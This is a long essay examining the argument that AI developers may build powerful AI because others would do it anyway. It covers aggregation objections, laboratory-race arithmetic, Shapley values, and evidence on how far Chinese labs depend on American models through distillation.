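# "Someone Else Would Do It Anyway": The Aggregation Critique in AI Development

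## The argument and the objection to it

The replaceability argument is the claim that an act does little harm, or is permissible, because someone else would have done it anyway. People who build AI systems, pay for them or make policy about them often use it to defend work that brings more powerful AI sooner, and some do so while agreeing that sooner is worse. The aggregation critique is the objection that if many actors reason this way at once, they may together do a large harm that none of them counts.

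Geoffrey Hinton applied the argument to his own career. His research on neural networks, mathematical models that roughly mimic the brain, underpins ChatGPT and its rivals. In May 2023 he announced that he was leaving Google so that he could speak freely about the dangers of AI. Cade Metz first reported this in the New York Times (Smithsonian Magazine, *The 'Godfather of A.I.' Now Warns of Its Dangers*). Hinton told the newspaper that he could not easily see how to keep bad actors from misusing the technology, and that he consoled himself with "the normal excuse: If I hadn't done it, somebody else would have" (Prakash 2023, *'The Godfather of A.I.' just quit Google*).

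By calling his earlier defence an "excuse", Hinton conceded that there was something to excuse. He has since given a different defence. rdnewsNOW reported that shortly before he received the Nobel Prize in physics in December 2024, he said he felt no guilty regret and would do the same again in the same circumstances. A year later, in remarks that Sun (2025) recorded, he said he had not been very aware of the risks when he did the early work. Few people starting similar work now could say that, which leaves them with the older defence that someone else would do it anyway.

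### The argument, premise by premise

Spelled out for someone who is deciding whether to take on a piece of AI work, the argument runs like this:

1. If I do not do this work, others will do it about as soon.
2. So my doing it changes little.
3. An act that changes little is not wrong on that account.
4. My doing it brings some further good.
5. So I may do it, and perhaps I should.

The words "about as soon" matter because critics of AI acceleration object to the timing, so replying that somebody would have got there eventually does not answer them. The opening premise also differs from the simpler excuse that others are doing it too. The blog post *Marginal risk is BS* imagines a laboratory so careless with dangerous viruses that it has a 1% chance each month of starting a pandemic. The laboratory then learns of another that is equally careless. Nobody would think that this makes the first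 laboratory's conduct acceptable, and the post concludes that AI developers should not excuse themselves by pointing at each other. This seems right as an answer to "others do it too", but it does not address replaceability. If the first laboratory closed, its 1% monthly risk would disappear, because the second would carry on as before. A replaceability argument would need the second laboratory to take over the first one's experiments, along with their risk.

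Premise 3, about right and wrong, comes most naturally to consequentialists, who judge acts by their results. On that view, an act is wrong when the results of that individual act are bad overall (Kagan 2011), so it is not wrong if the results would be the same without it. Asked by a reader whether a utilitarian should accept "someone else would", Taliaferro (2017) allowed that if nobody can prevent an injury, it may be an open question who brings it about. People who think some acts are wrong whatever their results need not grant even that.

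Without the further good, the argument shows at most that the work is neutral. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith's *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* shows how important that further good can be. He wrote the essay in November 2025, as he moved from a philanthropic funder to a leading AI company. He does not think the medical and economic benefits of superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) currently justify the risk of human extinction that comes with building it. In his view, the only viable justifications appeal to the possibility that someone else will build it anyway. He adds that bad versions of this are easy to come by, for example that others will build it and one would like to be part of the action, in which case the further good goes entirely to the speaker.

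### Two ways of measuring a change

"Changes little" can be measured against two baselines. The marginal effect of a choice is the difference one actor makes, whether everyone else carries on as they are or adjusts in response. The joint effect is the difference a whole group makes, compared with the group acting otherwise.

Ten friends agree to split a restaurant bill evenly. Each can order a dish that costs £20 more than the plain one and that they value at £10 more. Ordering it adds only £2 to each share, so a friend who orders it gets £10 of extra pleasure for £2. If all ten order it, each pays £20 more for the same £10 of pleasure and ends up £10 worse off than if they had all ordered the plain dish. Yet no friend gains by switching back alone. This is a collective action problem, in which each person does what is best for them given the others' choices, but everyone ends up worse off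 than if they had cooperated.

Now suppose that the restaurant has one bottle of a £40 wine left, and that any of the ten friends will order it if nobody else has. If one friend abstains, another orders it and nobody saves any money, but if all ten abstain, they save £4 each. The marginal effect of ordering the bottle is therefore zero, while the joint effect is £40. Someone who uses the replaceability argument cites only the marginal effect.

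Public choice theorists, who use economics to study group decisions, see a need for collective action wherever outcomes depend on the choices of people with different interests. According to the *State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 6, February 2022)* (2022), collective action in AI is easier when developers build a common platform, because their interests mostly align, and harder in a competitive race, where each developer's interest conflicts with the general one. In Clemson News' *AI exemplifies the 'free rider' problem*, the philosopher Tim Juvshik compares the race with climate change. Greenhouse gases and the risks of AI both spread beyond the country that produces them, and a country that regulates alone leaves the others free to carry on.

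### Four objections in one

The aggregation critique contains at least four separate claims:

- (a) Many small speed-ups add up to a large one.
- (b) The "others" who would do the work are partly people relying on the same argument, so the premise that others will do it leans on itself.
- (c) An act can be wrong because it belongs to a harmful set of acts, even if no single act in the set matters.
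- (d) Every actor may reason correctly and the result may still be worse for all of them.

Critics tend to combine these claims. Within a few paragraphs, *Marginal risk is BS* adds up small risks, objects morally to the "everyone else is doing it" excuse and calls for coordination. Any one of these claims can fail without the others failing, so the assumptions behind each should be examined separately.

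*Marginal risk is BS* objects that small risks add up. If ten companies each raise the risk of catastrophe by 1% in a month, the total rises by 10%, and a company that finds its own increment too large can move at the same pace in smaller steps. This objection requires each contribution, however small, to stay above zero even after others have adjusted. A reader of the post replied with a case in which most of the danger would remain without any one developer. Three developers each have an 80% chance of building an AI that could kill everyone, and whichever gets there first has only a 10% chance of having made it safe. The chance of doom is then 89.28%. With two developers it is 86.4%, so the third adds 2.88 percentage points, far less than a third of the total. The post's writer accepted that the original analysis was too naive, but noted that it is more accurate when each project's risk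 is smaller. (Ten independent risks of 1% do come to about 9.6%.) Still, adding 2.88 percentage points to the chance of human extinction is not a small harm by any ordinary standard. The objection can therefore apply even when a developer's share of the danger looks modest, because the replaceability argument treats a small share as if it were a small harm.

One objection to the argument is that it is circular. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, has written that "if one company does not build it, others will do so nearly as fast". Hoque replies in *Stop calling it inevitable* that Amodei and the heads of rival companies are driving AI development, not observing an unstoppable force. Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, consider a race to build whole-brain emulations, which are computer systems that copy the causal structure of a brain. They call the rationale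 for racing "perversely self-fulfilling" if every company acts on it.

There is some laboratory evidence that people behave this way. Falk, Neuber and Szech (2020), in *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes*, offered people money to agree to the killing of mice. Some participants decided alone about a single mouse. Others decided simultaneously in groups of eight, and all eight mice died if even one member agreed. A significantly larger share agreed in the groups, so the chance that somebody else would say yes seems to have led more people to say yes. A company's decision to train a new model is very different from this experiment, but the mechanism is the one the objection describes.

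The premise can be true even if the objection holds. Imagine ten firms, of which seven build only because they expect the rest to, and three would build whatever anyone did. If one of the seven drops out, the other nine carry on, as it predicted. If all seven drop out together, three firms remain. The circularity objection depends on many of the "others" resembling the seven, and on the three going more slowly on their own. Carlsmith doubts the first condition. Some actors in the race, and some who might enter it, say they will go ahead regardless, and he argues that a company cannot treat their choices as linked to its own. Amodei says something similar of authoritarian countries. Neither point refutes the objection, since a few committed racers do not show that everyone else is committed too.

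**Membership.** The third objection accepts the arithmetic but rejects the principle that an act is not wrong if it changes little. Of the four objections, only this one could hold even if a developer who refused would be perfectly replaced. Indiana University's *Who is responsible* gives the boldest version. If a million people knowingly act together to kill someone, each by dropping one grain of sand, then each is fully guilty of murder, because otherwise the murder would go unaccounted for. AI developers are not much like this group, since they compete and share no plan to harm anyone. Julia Nefsky's *Participation, Collective Impact, and Your Instrumental Significance* starts from a closer case, ordinary shoppers, who have no common plan either. No single purchase seems to make a difference, yet enough people choosing differently could prevent serious harm.

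The membership objection needs an account of why there is still a reason not to act when abstaining would change nothing. A sceptic can plausibly deny that any such reason exists. The objection also needs a rule for who belongs to the set. An engineer who trains a frontier model presumably does, but it is less clear whether the data centre's landlord or a customer with a monthly subscription does.

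The last objection, the trap, can apply even when nobody is making a mistake. It requires that each actor does better by going ahead, given what it expects of the others, and that all of them would prefer a world in which everybody held back. AI Impacts' *Incentives to create AI systems known to pose extinction risks* gives an example of how the first condition can arise. A person must choose between deploying the largest model yet and trying to call the project off. They think there is a 1% chance that this model is the dangerous one, and calling it off would be a huge blow to their career. They may well go ahead without making any error by their own standards.

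It is less certain whether AI development as a whole has this structure. Carlsmith argues in a later essay, *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, that an actor who expects its rivals to hold back may want to hold back too, simply because a catastrophe would be so bad for it. The problem is then more a lack of trust that rivals will hold back than a temptation to race ahead while they do. He also notes that an actor who thinks the risk is imaginary would not want joint restraint, and so is not trapped.

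Where the trap exists, it is a much better argument for agreements and regulation than for quitting alone. One can accept that the trap exists and still keep the replaceability argument. Carlsmith does roughly this. He thinks a wiser and more coordinated world would not let any company pursue superintelligence given what we know now, but he denies that Anthropic should therefore shut down unilaterally.

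### Where the argument is sound

Suppose an engineer is the first choice among two hundred applicants for a job at an AI company. The company would hire the runner-up, who is nearly as good, within a week. If she declines, the company loses about a week of one person's work. If she accepts and reports faults that the runner-up would have let pass, she does some good and barely speeds up the company's work. The other applicants mostly want the salary and would have applied without hearing the replaceability argument, so her forecast that someone else would take the job is not circular. They also do not share a wish that all two hundred would refuse. She might still worry about taking part in something harmful, but if she judges acts by their results, she has a good argument for taking the job.

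The example works only if the replacement arrives promptly and does work of the same quality, which people tend to assume without checking. It also matters what each person would otherwise have done. If the runner-up leaves a post in safety research to fill the gap, the engineer's refusal deprives that field of a researcher, and so does her acceptance if she would have gone into safety research herself. Carlsmith raises the same difficulty on a larger scale when he compares the present world with one in which Anthropic does not exist. He thinks the world without Anthropic is worse, but warns that the comparison must include whatever Anthropic's staff would be doing instead.

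Hinton's own case is much harder to assess than the engineer's. He shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with two colleagues, so other people were on the same track. But three is a small number, and replacement is likely to be slower when few people can do the work. His excuse depends on whether the field would have lost months or decades without him, and the prize doesn't show which.

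### Whether faster is worse

All of these objections depend on the premise that acceleration does harm, which some people deny. Those people need no excuse for speeding AI up, and the aggregation critique doesn't apply to them until that disagreement is settled. A reader of the Substack writer Nicholas Decker restates his view as an argument that current AI is aligned (it reliably does what its users want), that future AI will probably behave like current AI but be smarter, and that future AI will therefore be aligned by default. The reader objects that the same reasoning gives the opposite answer if current AI is not aligned.

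Someone can also take the danger seriously and still doubt that slowing down helps. Carlsmith supports efforts at restraint but lists several ways they could do net harm. They could concentrate power in whoever controls the slowed technology, or cede ground to authoritarian governments. They could also build up an "overhang", a store of unused progress that later reaches an unprepared society all at once.

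If faster AI is good, the same reasoning applies to credit. Many small speed-ups add up to a large benefit, and people whom others could easily have replaced deserve less credit for it. People seem to judge credit this way. Wu and Gerstenberg (2024), in *If not me, then who?*, asked participants about a village where a carpenter, a blacksmith and a tailor build a ship together. When the village had four carpenters, four blacksmiths and only two tailors, their model predicted that people would hold the tailor more responsible for the finished ship, and it explained participants' judgements well across three experiments. The main experiments covered only successes, so they do not show that being replaceable would reduce a carpenter's blame as much if the ship had been built to do harm.

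## One actor's effect and everyone's effect

Of the four objections, the claim that many small speed-ups add up to a large one is the easiest to check with numbers, but adding up each laboratory's marginal effect usually gives the wrong total. The marginal effects of ten laboratories can add up to a small part of their combined effect or, in other circumstances, to ten times that effect.

### Ten laboratories and one capability

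Suppose ten laboratories are trying to build a system with some dangerous capability. Each succeeds at a rate of 0.05 a year, roughly a 5% chance in any given year, and no laboratory's progress affects any other's. The rates of independent events add, so the ten together succeed at a rate of 0.5 a year. The average wait for the first success is one divided by the combined rate, or 1/(0.05n) years for n laboratories. That is 2 years for ten laboratories and 2.22 years for nine.

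If one of the ten laboratories quits, it delays the capability by 0.22 years, a little under three months. Ten delays of that size add up to 2.2 years. But if nine quit, the remaining one would take 20 years on average, and if all ten quit, the capability never arrives.

The missing years come from the later departures. Going from n laboratories to n − 1 adds 20/(n(n − 1)) years to the wait, which is 0.22 years for the first laboratory to leave, 1 year for the sixth and 10 years for the ninth. A laboratory calculating its own marginal effect assumes the other nine stay, so it gets the smallest figure, 0.22 years, and all ten can correctly reach that figure at the same time.

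Seven of the ten firms imagined earlier were building only because they expected the others to. If those seven left together, the wait would rise from 2 years to 6.7, an increase of 4.7 years. If each of them estimated only the delay its own exit would cause, the seven estimates would add up to just 1.6 years.

The size of the marginal effect also depends on the question being asked. With ten laboratories, the chance that the capability arrives within five years is 92%, and with nine it is 89%, a difference of 2.3 percentage points. If the question is whether the capability ever arrives, one laboratory's effect is zero, because the other nine will eventually develop it.

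A three-month delay may not be small. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models three laboratories racing through the period in which AI goes from automating programming to outdoing human scientists in every field. He assumes a 75% chance of catastrophe at racing speed, a figure from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In his model, that chance would fall to about 73% if all three laboratories took one month longer. His numbers are illustrative, and a month of delay before that period begins could reduce the risk by much less. Still, a person who accepts anything like these numbers can't dismiss a delay of nearly three months.

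### When rivals take over the work

The example so far assumes that the nine remaining laboratories carry on as before. In practice they may hire the departing laboratory's staff and attract its investors. Absorption is the share of a withdrawn actor's contribution that others take over. At 50% absorption, the nine laboratories' combined rate is 0.475 a year and the delay shrinks to about five and a half weeks. At 90% the delay is about a week, and at 100% it is zero.

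None of this changes the delay when all ten leave, since nobody is left to do the absorbing. Absorption matters a great deal when fewer leave, as this table of average delays in years shows.

| Laboratories that leave together | Others take over nothing | Others take over half | Others take over everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.22 | 0.11 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.86 | 0.35 | 0 |
| 7 | 4.67 | 1.08 | 0 |
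| 9 | 18 | 1.64 | 0 |
| 10 | never arrives | never arrives | never arrives |

The right-hand columns support the replaceability argument more than critics tend to admit. If rivals could take over all the work of the laboratories that left, nine leaving together would achieve nothing, and all ten would have to leave to make a difference. But the table uses the same rate of absorption however many laboratories leave, which seems unlikely. Nine laboratories could probably hire the staff of a tenth, but three would struggle to hire the staff of seven or persuade the investors in all seven to move their money. Absorption could therefore be nearly complete for one departure and much lower for seven, so evidence about what happens when one laboratory leaves is a poor guide to what would happen if many did.

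Rivals can also change how hard they work. Economists have studied this in patent races, often with the same arithmetic as the ten laboratories. *Market Structure and Innovation* (Loury, 1979) models identical firms that each pay up front for a random completion date, with the prize going to the earliest to finish. The more rivals there are, the less each firm invests, because each has a smaller chance of winning back its money. The first success still comes sooner, because the extra firms more than make up for the smaller budgets. When a firm leaves, the others therefore spend more but do not fully replace it, so absorption is above zero and below one.

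Lee and Wilde (1980), in *Market Structure and Innovation*, changed one assumption and got the opposite response. In their model, firms pay for research as a running cost until one of them wins. A race with more firms ends sooner, so each firm expects to pay for less time and can afford to spend faster. When a firm leaves, the remaining firms spend more slowly, and the delay is longer than if they had kept spending at the same rate. AI laboratories have costs of both kinds, since they commit to data centres in advance and pay salaries and electricity bills as they go. Theory alone therefore does not settle even the direction of the response, which has to be determined from evidence on how real rivals behave.

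Absorption also depends on a rival's position in the race. *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* argues that a follower should drop out if the leader can guarantee staying ahead until the end, even if the follower's chance of winning is almost as good. If so, a leader's departure might bring back firms that had dropped out, which would raise absorption just when the departing firm looked most important.

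In Gan's model of three laboratories, rivals slow down when one laboratory does, but that laboratory's effect is still much smaller than the joint effect. Each laboratory starts by using half its computing power for research that makes its models more capable. If one cuts that share almost to zero, the other two cut theirs only to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%. If a common rule held all three to the same near-zero share, the chance would fall to 6%. Gan calculates that the lone laboratory achieves 27% of the joint reduction, so three such efforts, counted separately, would add up to 81% of it. The gap is narrower than in the first-arrival model, partly because each laboratory in Gan's model adds its own risk and the danger does not depend on who arrives first. The rivals' response also depends on Gan's assumptions. If the prize for leading the market were less than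 three times what a laboratory is worth without it, rivals would respond to a small cut in research by speeding up.

### What happens when the laboratories are not independent

The example assumes that the ten laboratories succeed or fail independently, which may not be true of real ones. If all ten were instead waiting for the same new generation of chips, and each could build the system within a week of getting them, nine could leave and the capability would arrive on almost the same day. Almost all of the delay would come from the tenth departure. The replaceability argument would then be stronger for any one laboratory, but the joint effect would be just as large.

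Shared discoveries, by contrast, increase the effect of one laboratory's departure. Suppose the laboratories publish their findings, and each one's yearly rate is 0.005 times the number of laboratories publishing. Ten laboratories still have a rate of 0.05 each and wait 2 years. But when one leaves and stops publishing, the other nine slow down as well, and the wait rises to 2.47 years. The departure now adds five and a half months to the wait, about double the earlier figure. One laboratory on its own would need 200 years. Under these conditions, a laboratory that judges its effect only by its own chance of getting there first will badly underestimate it.

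Publication could change the laboratories' incentives as well as the arithmetic. In Gan's model, if every laboratory published every finding immediately, none could get ahead, and each would bear all the added danger from its own research. The laboratories would then slow to the pace they would have chosen jointly. Gan notes that real releases come with a lag, companies keep some research private, and published findings also reach foreign rivals. His result is therefore a benchmark that existing open releases don't meet.

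The model also assumes that a laboratory's chance of success next year doesn't depend on how long it has been working. *Competition and Sequential Research and Development* (2025) notes that patent-race models often make this assumption, which keeps the mathematics simple. The assumption fits AI poorly, because progress there builds on earlier progress and laboratories can roughly predict when their next systems will be ready. Suppose the leader is certain to arrive in 24 months, the runner-up in 27 and the other eight after that. If the leader leaves, the delay is three months. If any other laboratory leaves instead, there is no delay, so the ten marginal effects add up to three months. A researcher at the fifth-placed laboratory could then truthfully say that the laboratory's work does not bring the date forward, provided that it doesn't help or hurry the leader.

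### When one is enough, and when everyone is needed

The ten laboratories waiting for chips come close to overdetermination, in which several acts are each enough for an outcome and no single one is needed. Sempere (2019), in *Shapley values*, gives a pure case in which ten people each copy GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, and release it to the public. He supposes that the first release does all the damage, which he sets at 10 million units. Each person can correctly say that the other nine would have done it anyway. Their ten marginal effects add up to zero, even though the total damage is 10 million units. Sempere's other example is Newton and Leibniz, who invented calculus at about the same time. If either had never lived, the other would still have invented it, so measured by marginal effect, neither contributed anything.

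In such a case, the acts together can make a difference even if no single act did. This is easy to miss when each person reports only their own effect. The arithmetic doesn't settle whether anyone is to blame, which is a moral question.

The reverse case arises when every contributor is necessary. In another of Sempere's examples, two donors each have $1,000, and a project that would produce 15 units of good needs both donations. Each donor can truthfully say that the 15 units would not exist without him, so together they claim 30 units, which is double counting. This reasoning can also lead to worse decisions. Each donor could instead have funded a separate $1,000 project worth 10 units, for a total of 20. If both look for the largest marginal effect and each expects the other to join in, they choose the joint project and produce 15.

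Some AI development might depend on suppliers that nobody could replace. Suppose that training a frontier model requires three of them: a chip designer, a factory and the maker of the factory's machines. Each could stop the project by withdrawing, so each one's marginal effect is the whole project, and none of them can use the replaceability argument. The laboratory that buys the chips has a marginal effect close to zero if nine competitors are ready to buy them in its place. If responsibility depended only on marginal effect, each supplier would be fully responsible for the model and the laboratory would have almost no responsibility. That is an odd result, because the laboratory chose to build the model.

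### The Shapley value

The Shapley value, named after the mathematician Lloyd Shapley, divides a total among its contributors so that the shares always add up to the total. Each person's share is the amount the total changes when they join, averaged over every order in which the contributors could join one at a time.

When any one of ten people is enough to bring about an outcome, each has a marginal effect of 0, because the other nine would still bring it about. The Shapley value averages each person's contribution over every order in which the ten could join. The first to join contributes the whole outcome and the rest add nothing. Each person comes first in a tenth of the orders, so each has a Shapley value of 1/10 of the total. In Sempere's GPT-2 example, each person's share is 1 million units of damage.

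The same method applies to the first-arrival model if the total is the chance that the capability arrives within five years. That chance is 92% with ten laboratories and zero with none, so each laboratory's share is 9.2 percentage points, four times its marginal effect of 2.3. The method can also divide an effect among causes instead of actors. Gan's laboratories race because there is a prize for leading the market and because each counts only a third of the danger that its speed adds. Removing the prize first eliminates 91% of the extra risk from racing. Removing it second, after each laboratory has been made to count the full danger of its own research, eliminates only 39%. Gan reports the average of the two orders, 65%.

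Sempere argues that people who want to do good should maximise their Shapley value instead of their marginal effect, which he calls counterfactual impact. He requires that contributors' shares add up to the total, that equal contributors get equal shares, that the order of arrival not matter, and that someone whose presence never changes anything get nothing. The Shapley value is the only rule that meets these requirements and a technical condition about adding separate projects. It also does better in his own examples. The two donors would each get 7.5 units for the joint project and 10 for a solo one, so both would choose the solo projects, which produce more in total. In another example, twenty people could each be an indispensable part of a project worth 100 units, or could each do something worth 10 alone. They produce 100 units if they all maximise their marginal effect and 200 if they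 maximise their Shapley value.

The Shapley value can give a replaceable person a very small share. Sempere considers a job that would produce 100 units of good, with several equally qualified applicants who would otherwise be idle. With three applicants, the employer gets 75 units and each applicant gets 8.33. With n applicants, the employer gets n/(n + 1) of the total. (Sempere prints 85.71 for seven applicants, which is the figure for six; seven gives 87.5.) If the two hundred applicants in the earlier hiring example are equally good, each gets about 0.0025% of the total. So on this measure too, an engineer who takes a job that many others could have done gets a very small share of her employer's effect, and the company gets almost all of it.

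The shares also depend on who counts as a separate contributor. In Sempere's example, a charity sends vaccination reminders, which are useful only because the government has built clinics. If the government counts as one contributor, the charity's share is 250,000 extra vaccinations. If it counts as ten agencies, all of them necessary, the charity's share falls to about 45,000, though the work and the total number of vaccinations are the same. Similarly, if any one of ten AI laboratories could do a job alone, each gets a tenth. If one company then splits its laboratory into two, each still able to do the job alone, there are eleven contributors and the company's share rises to 2/11. No obvious fact determines whether an AI company is one contributor, a handful of teams or several thousand employees.

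### Dividing credit and deciding what to do

These problems could perhaps be settled by convention. The more serious reply to Sempere is that a fair division of credit or blame does not tell anyone what to do next. When all ten people are needed, the last to join brings about the whole outcome. Each person comes last in a tenth of the possible orders, so each has a Shapley value of 1/10, the same as when any one of the ten is enough. But one person's refusal would prevent the outcome only when all ten are needed. Someone deciding whether to refuse needs to know which case he is in, and he can't learn that from his Shapley value.

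Sempere's donors raise the same difficulty. Suppose one of them has already given his $1,000 to the joint project and cannot get it back. The other can now produce 15 units by completing the project or 10 by giving elsewhere. If she compares her Shapley value of 7.5 with the 10, she gives elsewhere, and the world is 5 units worse off. Defenders of the Shapley value can answer that the first donor no longer has a choice to make, so his donation should be treated as part of the background. The second donor is then the only one deciding, and her Shapley value equals her marginal effect. I think this answer works, but it shifts the dispute to whose choices are still open. Carlsmith raised that question about AI laboratories when he doubted that committed racers could be treated as linked to one's own company. If rivals are certain to go ahead, the marginal effect is the right guide for a single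 laboratory.

David Manheim's *Cooperative or Competitive Altruism, and Antisocial Counterfactuals* describes three teams deciding whether to try to develop a vaccine, each with an independent 50% chance of success. If the other two teams go ahead, a team's marginal effect is 12.5%, the chance that it succeeds while both others fail. The three marginal effects add up to 37.5%, but the chance that at least one team succeeds is 87.5%. Manheim worries that if each team decides on the basis of its 12.5%, all three may give up on a vaccine that was clearly worth pursuing. A commenter replied that the 12.5% assumes the other two teams will certainly try. If they might drop out for the same reason, the figure is too low and each team has to recalculate it. This is a numerical example of the circularity objection. The 12.5% is correct given its assumption, but the assumption would be false if all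 three teams acted on it.

The Shapley value does not solve their problem. The same commenter supposed that a vaccine is worth 8 units and that each attempt costs 2. One team trying gives an expected gain of 2 units after costs, two teams also give 2, and three give only 1. Each team's Shapley share of the benefit with three teams is 2.33 units, which covers its cost, so all three try and lose half of the available gain. If the vaccine is worth only three times the cost of an attempt, each team's share is 0.875 of its cost and nobody tries, although one team trying alone would expect to get back one and a half times what it spent.

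The commenter's solution was for the three teams to talk, work out how many attempts are worth making, and agree on who makes them. Three teams that want the same vaccine can do that without calculating each team's share. Agreeing is harder for competing laboratories, because each would prefer that one of the others stand aside.

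## How far rivals' progress depends on one's own

Each of the three vaccine teams needed to know what the other two would do if it dropped out. AI laboratories face the same question. The replaceability argument starts from the premise that others will do the work about as soon. The usual defense of this premise, that rivals are determined to carry on, does not establish it, because determined rivals may still go more slowly without the leader. The best evidence on this concerns Chinese AI laboratories, the rivals that American companies and officials cite most often.

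### Independent rivals, followers and reactive rivals

An independent rival moves at its own pace whatever the leader does. A follower makes some of its progress by copying the leader's products or learning from them which ideas work. A reactive rival doesn't need the leader's work, but it hurries because it expects the leader to hurry. A real rival can combine these types.

How much of a follower's progress is borrowed from the leader matters when the leader considers slowing down. Suppose a leader that is seven months ahead works at half speed for a year, making the progress that would have taken six months at its old pace. The borrowed part of the follower's progress slows in step with the leader's.

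| Rival | Rival's progress in that year | Leader's remaining lead |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 12 months' worth | 1 month |
| Follower that owes half its progress to the leader | 9 months' worth | 4 months |
| Follower that owes all its progress to the leader | 6 months' worth | 7 months |

A reactive rival that matched the slowdown would also stay seven months behind, though it could change its mind at any time.

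Amodei's September 2026 proposal to slow AI development treats China as an independent rival. He wrote that if democracies slow down by more than their lead, projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party "will pull ahead". Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* starts from this passage. Pacing is the usual name for deliberately slowing the growth of the most advanced AI. If Chinese laboratories are followers, the lead shrinks more slowly than Amodei's sentence implies, and the United States can slow down for longer before losing it.

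### What Chinese laboratories get from American ones

In December 2026 ChinaTalk, a newsletter about China and technology, tried to work out what would happen to Chinese AI if American laboratories slowed down. The analysis starts from the present gap. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, finds that Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14. DeepSeek-V3.2, a Chinese model released in December 2025, scored 144.6 on Epoch's index, which combines many test results into one score. OpenAI's o4-mini had scored 144.9 in April 2025, about seven and a half months earlier.

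The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, calculates that the top American laboratories have about 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese ones, even after counting what the Chinese rent abroad. If computing power were all that mattered, this advantage would give the American laboratories a lead of about 13 months, judging by how capabilities have grown with computing power in the past.

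Something must therefore be closing the gap, and the Institute points to distillation. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, describes distillation as prompting one model and using its answers to train another. Many developers distill their own models, or other developers' models with permission, but the dispute is about Chinese laboratories distilling American models without permission. The Institute estimates that distillation recovers about 6.5 of the 13 months, which leaves a gap close to the one Epoch measures.

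The 13-month and 6.5-month figures both come from a model, and nobody has observed a Chinese AI industry cut off from American AI. ChinaTalk says that the Institute calibrated the second figure on scarce evidence, such as experiments with DeepSeek's R1 model, released in January 2025. In Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*, Saif Khan gives a similar estimate, that the gap could almost double without distillation. Khan's estimate is probably not independent confirmation, since he and Fist were writing about pacing for the Institute in August 2026.

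ChinaTalk suspects that 6.5 months is too low, because distillation is only one way Chinese laboratories can benefit from following American ones. American laboratories pay a premium for training data and practice tasks that sell for much less months later, so a laboratory that waits can get the same result and spend the savings on something else. Chinese laboratories can also steal secrets or read about techniques that American companies have shown to work.

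A laboratory can help its rivals just by showing that something can be done. Epoch AI calls this a "four minute mile" effect, after the running record, because once one laboratory makes a breakthrough, others know it is worth putting a lot of effort into reproducing it. OpenAI released o1, the first of the models that reason at length before answering, in September 2024 and said little about how it worked. DeepSeek released R1, its own reasoning model, four months later. Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, use this case to argue that a leader who speeds up often speeds up its competitors too. The launch of ChatGPT in 2022 may also be why DeepSeek builds these models at all, since a source told AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* that without it the company would probably be working on self-driving cars.

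### Why a slower leader would slow its followers

American developers have no better model to learn from, so they rely increasingly on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and learns from what succeeds. According to the Hindustan Times, this now takes more than half of their computing resources, up from 5% in early 2024. A laboratory can avoid much of that computation through distillation, which means training its model on the outputs of a stronger one. In one study, a small DeepSeek model trained on 800,000 examples from the company's most powerful model improved from 14.6% to 45.8% on a mathematics test. Because the stronger model was also Chinese, the study shows how well distillation works, but not how much Chinese developers depend on American models.

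If American laboratories waited six months longer to release each new model, Chinese laboratories would have to wait six months longer to distil it. ChinaTalk argues that if distillation saves them about six months, the balance between the two countries might barely change. The American companies would still have the models internally, so their true lead could even grow.

A limit on computing power works differently because each step in capability takes a multiple of the computing power of the last. If the Institute's figure of 13 months for a sixteenfold advantage follows a logarithmic rule, each doubling of the advantage adds 3.25 months to the lead. American laboratories would then lose about three months of their lead by giving up half their computing power, and six and a half by giving up three-quarters. Distillation would also help rivals less as the gap closed, since a laboratory has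 little to learn from a model no better than its own. ChinaTalk concludes that such limits would reduce the American lead but probably not eliminate it, and that the United States could regulate without an agreement with China.

A seven-month gap is already a problem for the premise that others will do it "about as soon". If American development stopped, a Chinese laboratory would take at least some months to reach the point where the Americans had left off, and longer without new American work to copy. But these figures describe American AI as a whole. If a single American company stopped, other American companies close behind it would keep releasing models for Chinese laboratories to learn from. The evidence on distillation is therefore a good reason for a national rule that slows every American laboratory, but a much weaker reason for one laboratory to slow down alone.

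### How reliable the estimates are

The estimates of dependence measure how far behind Chinese laboratories are, not how fast they progress. A laboratory that always stays 13 months behind the leader is progressing just as fast as the leader. So if distillation recovers half of the expected lead, that would not show that a follower owes half its progress to the leader, as in the constructed example. No source here measures how much of a follower's progress depends on the leader. scaling01 makes a related distinction in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* "Seven months behind" usually means that the leader reached the follower's present level seven months ago. Estimating how long the follower will need to reach the leader's present level requires a forecast, which depends on assumptions about computing power and talent.

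Estimates of the gap also depend on who measures it. Hindustan Times' *China is having another AI moment* reports an analysis that put Chinese models four to six months behind on public tests but eight to ten months behind on private ones, perhaps because developers had trained, possibly unwittingly, for the published questions. The American government's testing centre put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind and said the gap was widening. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* notes that an independent index showed the gap holding steady, and that the centre probably has a political agenda. Britain's AI Security Institute, as NDTV reported in July 2026, put the leading open-weight Chinese models (which anyone can download) only four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten for most of 2025. ChinaTalk would add about two months to Epoch's figure, because American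 companies often keep their best models private for months before release.

Some people who build models doubt that distillation matters this much. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), written by an employee of the AI company Zyphra, says that laboratories mostly use distilled data to get a model started and that the large gains come from reinforcement learning afterwards. It also says that Chinese laboratories distil because it is cheap and convenient, and that they could hire Chinese experts to write the training data if they had to. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* takes a middle position, arguing that most distillation is routine data processing but that a laboratory without its own training methods for a particular skill can gain a great deal in that skill by copying the leader.

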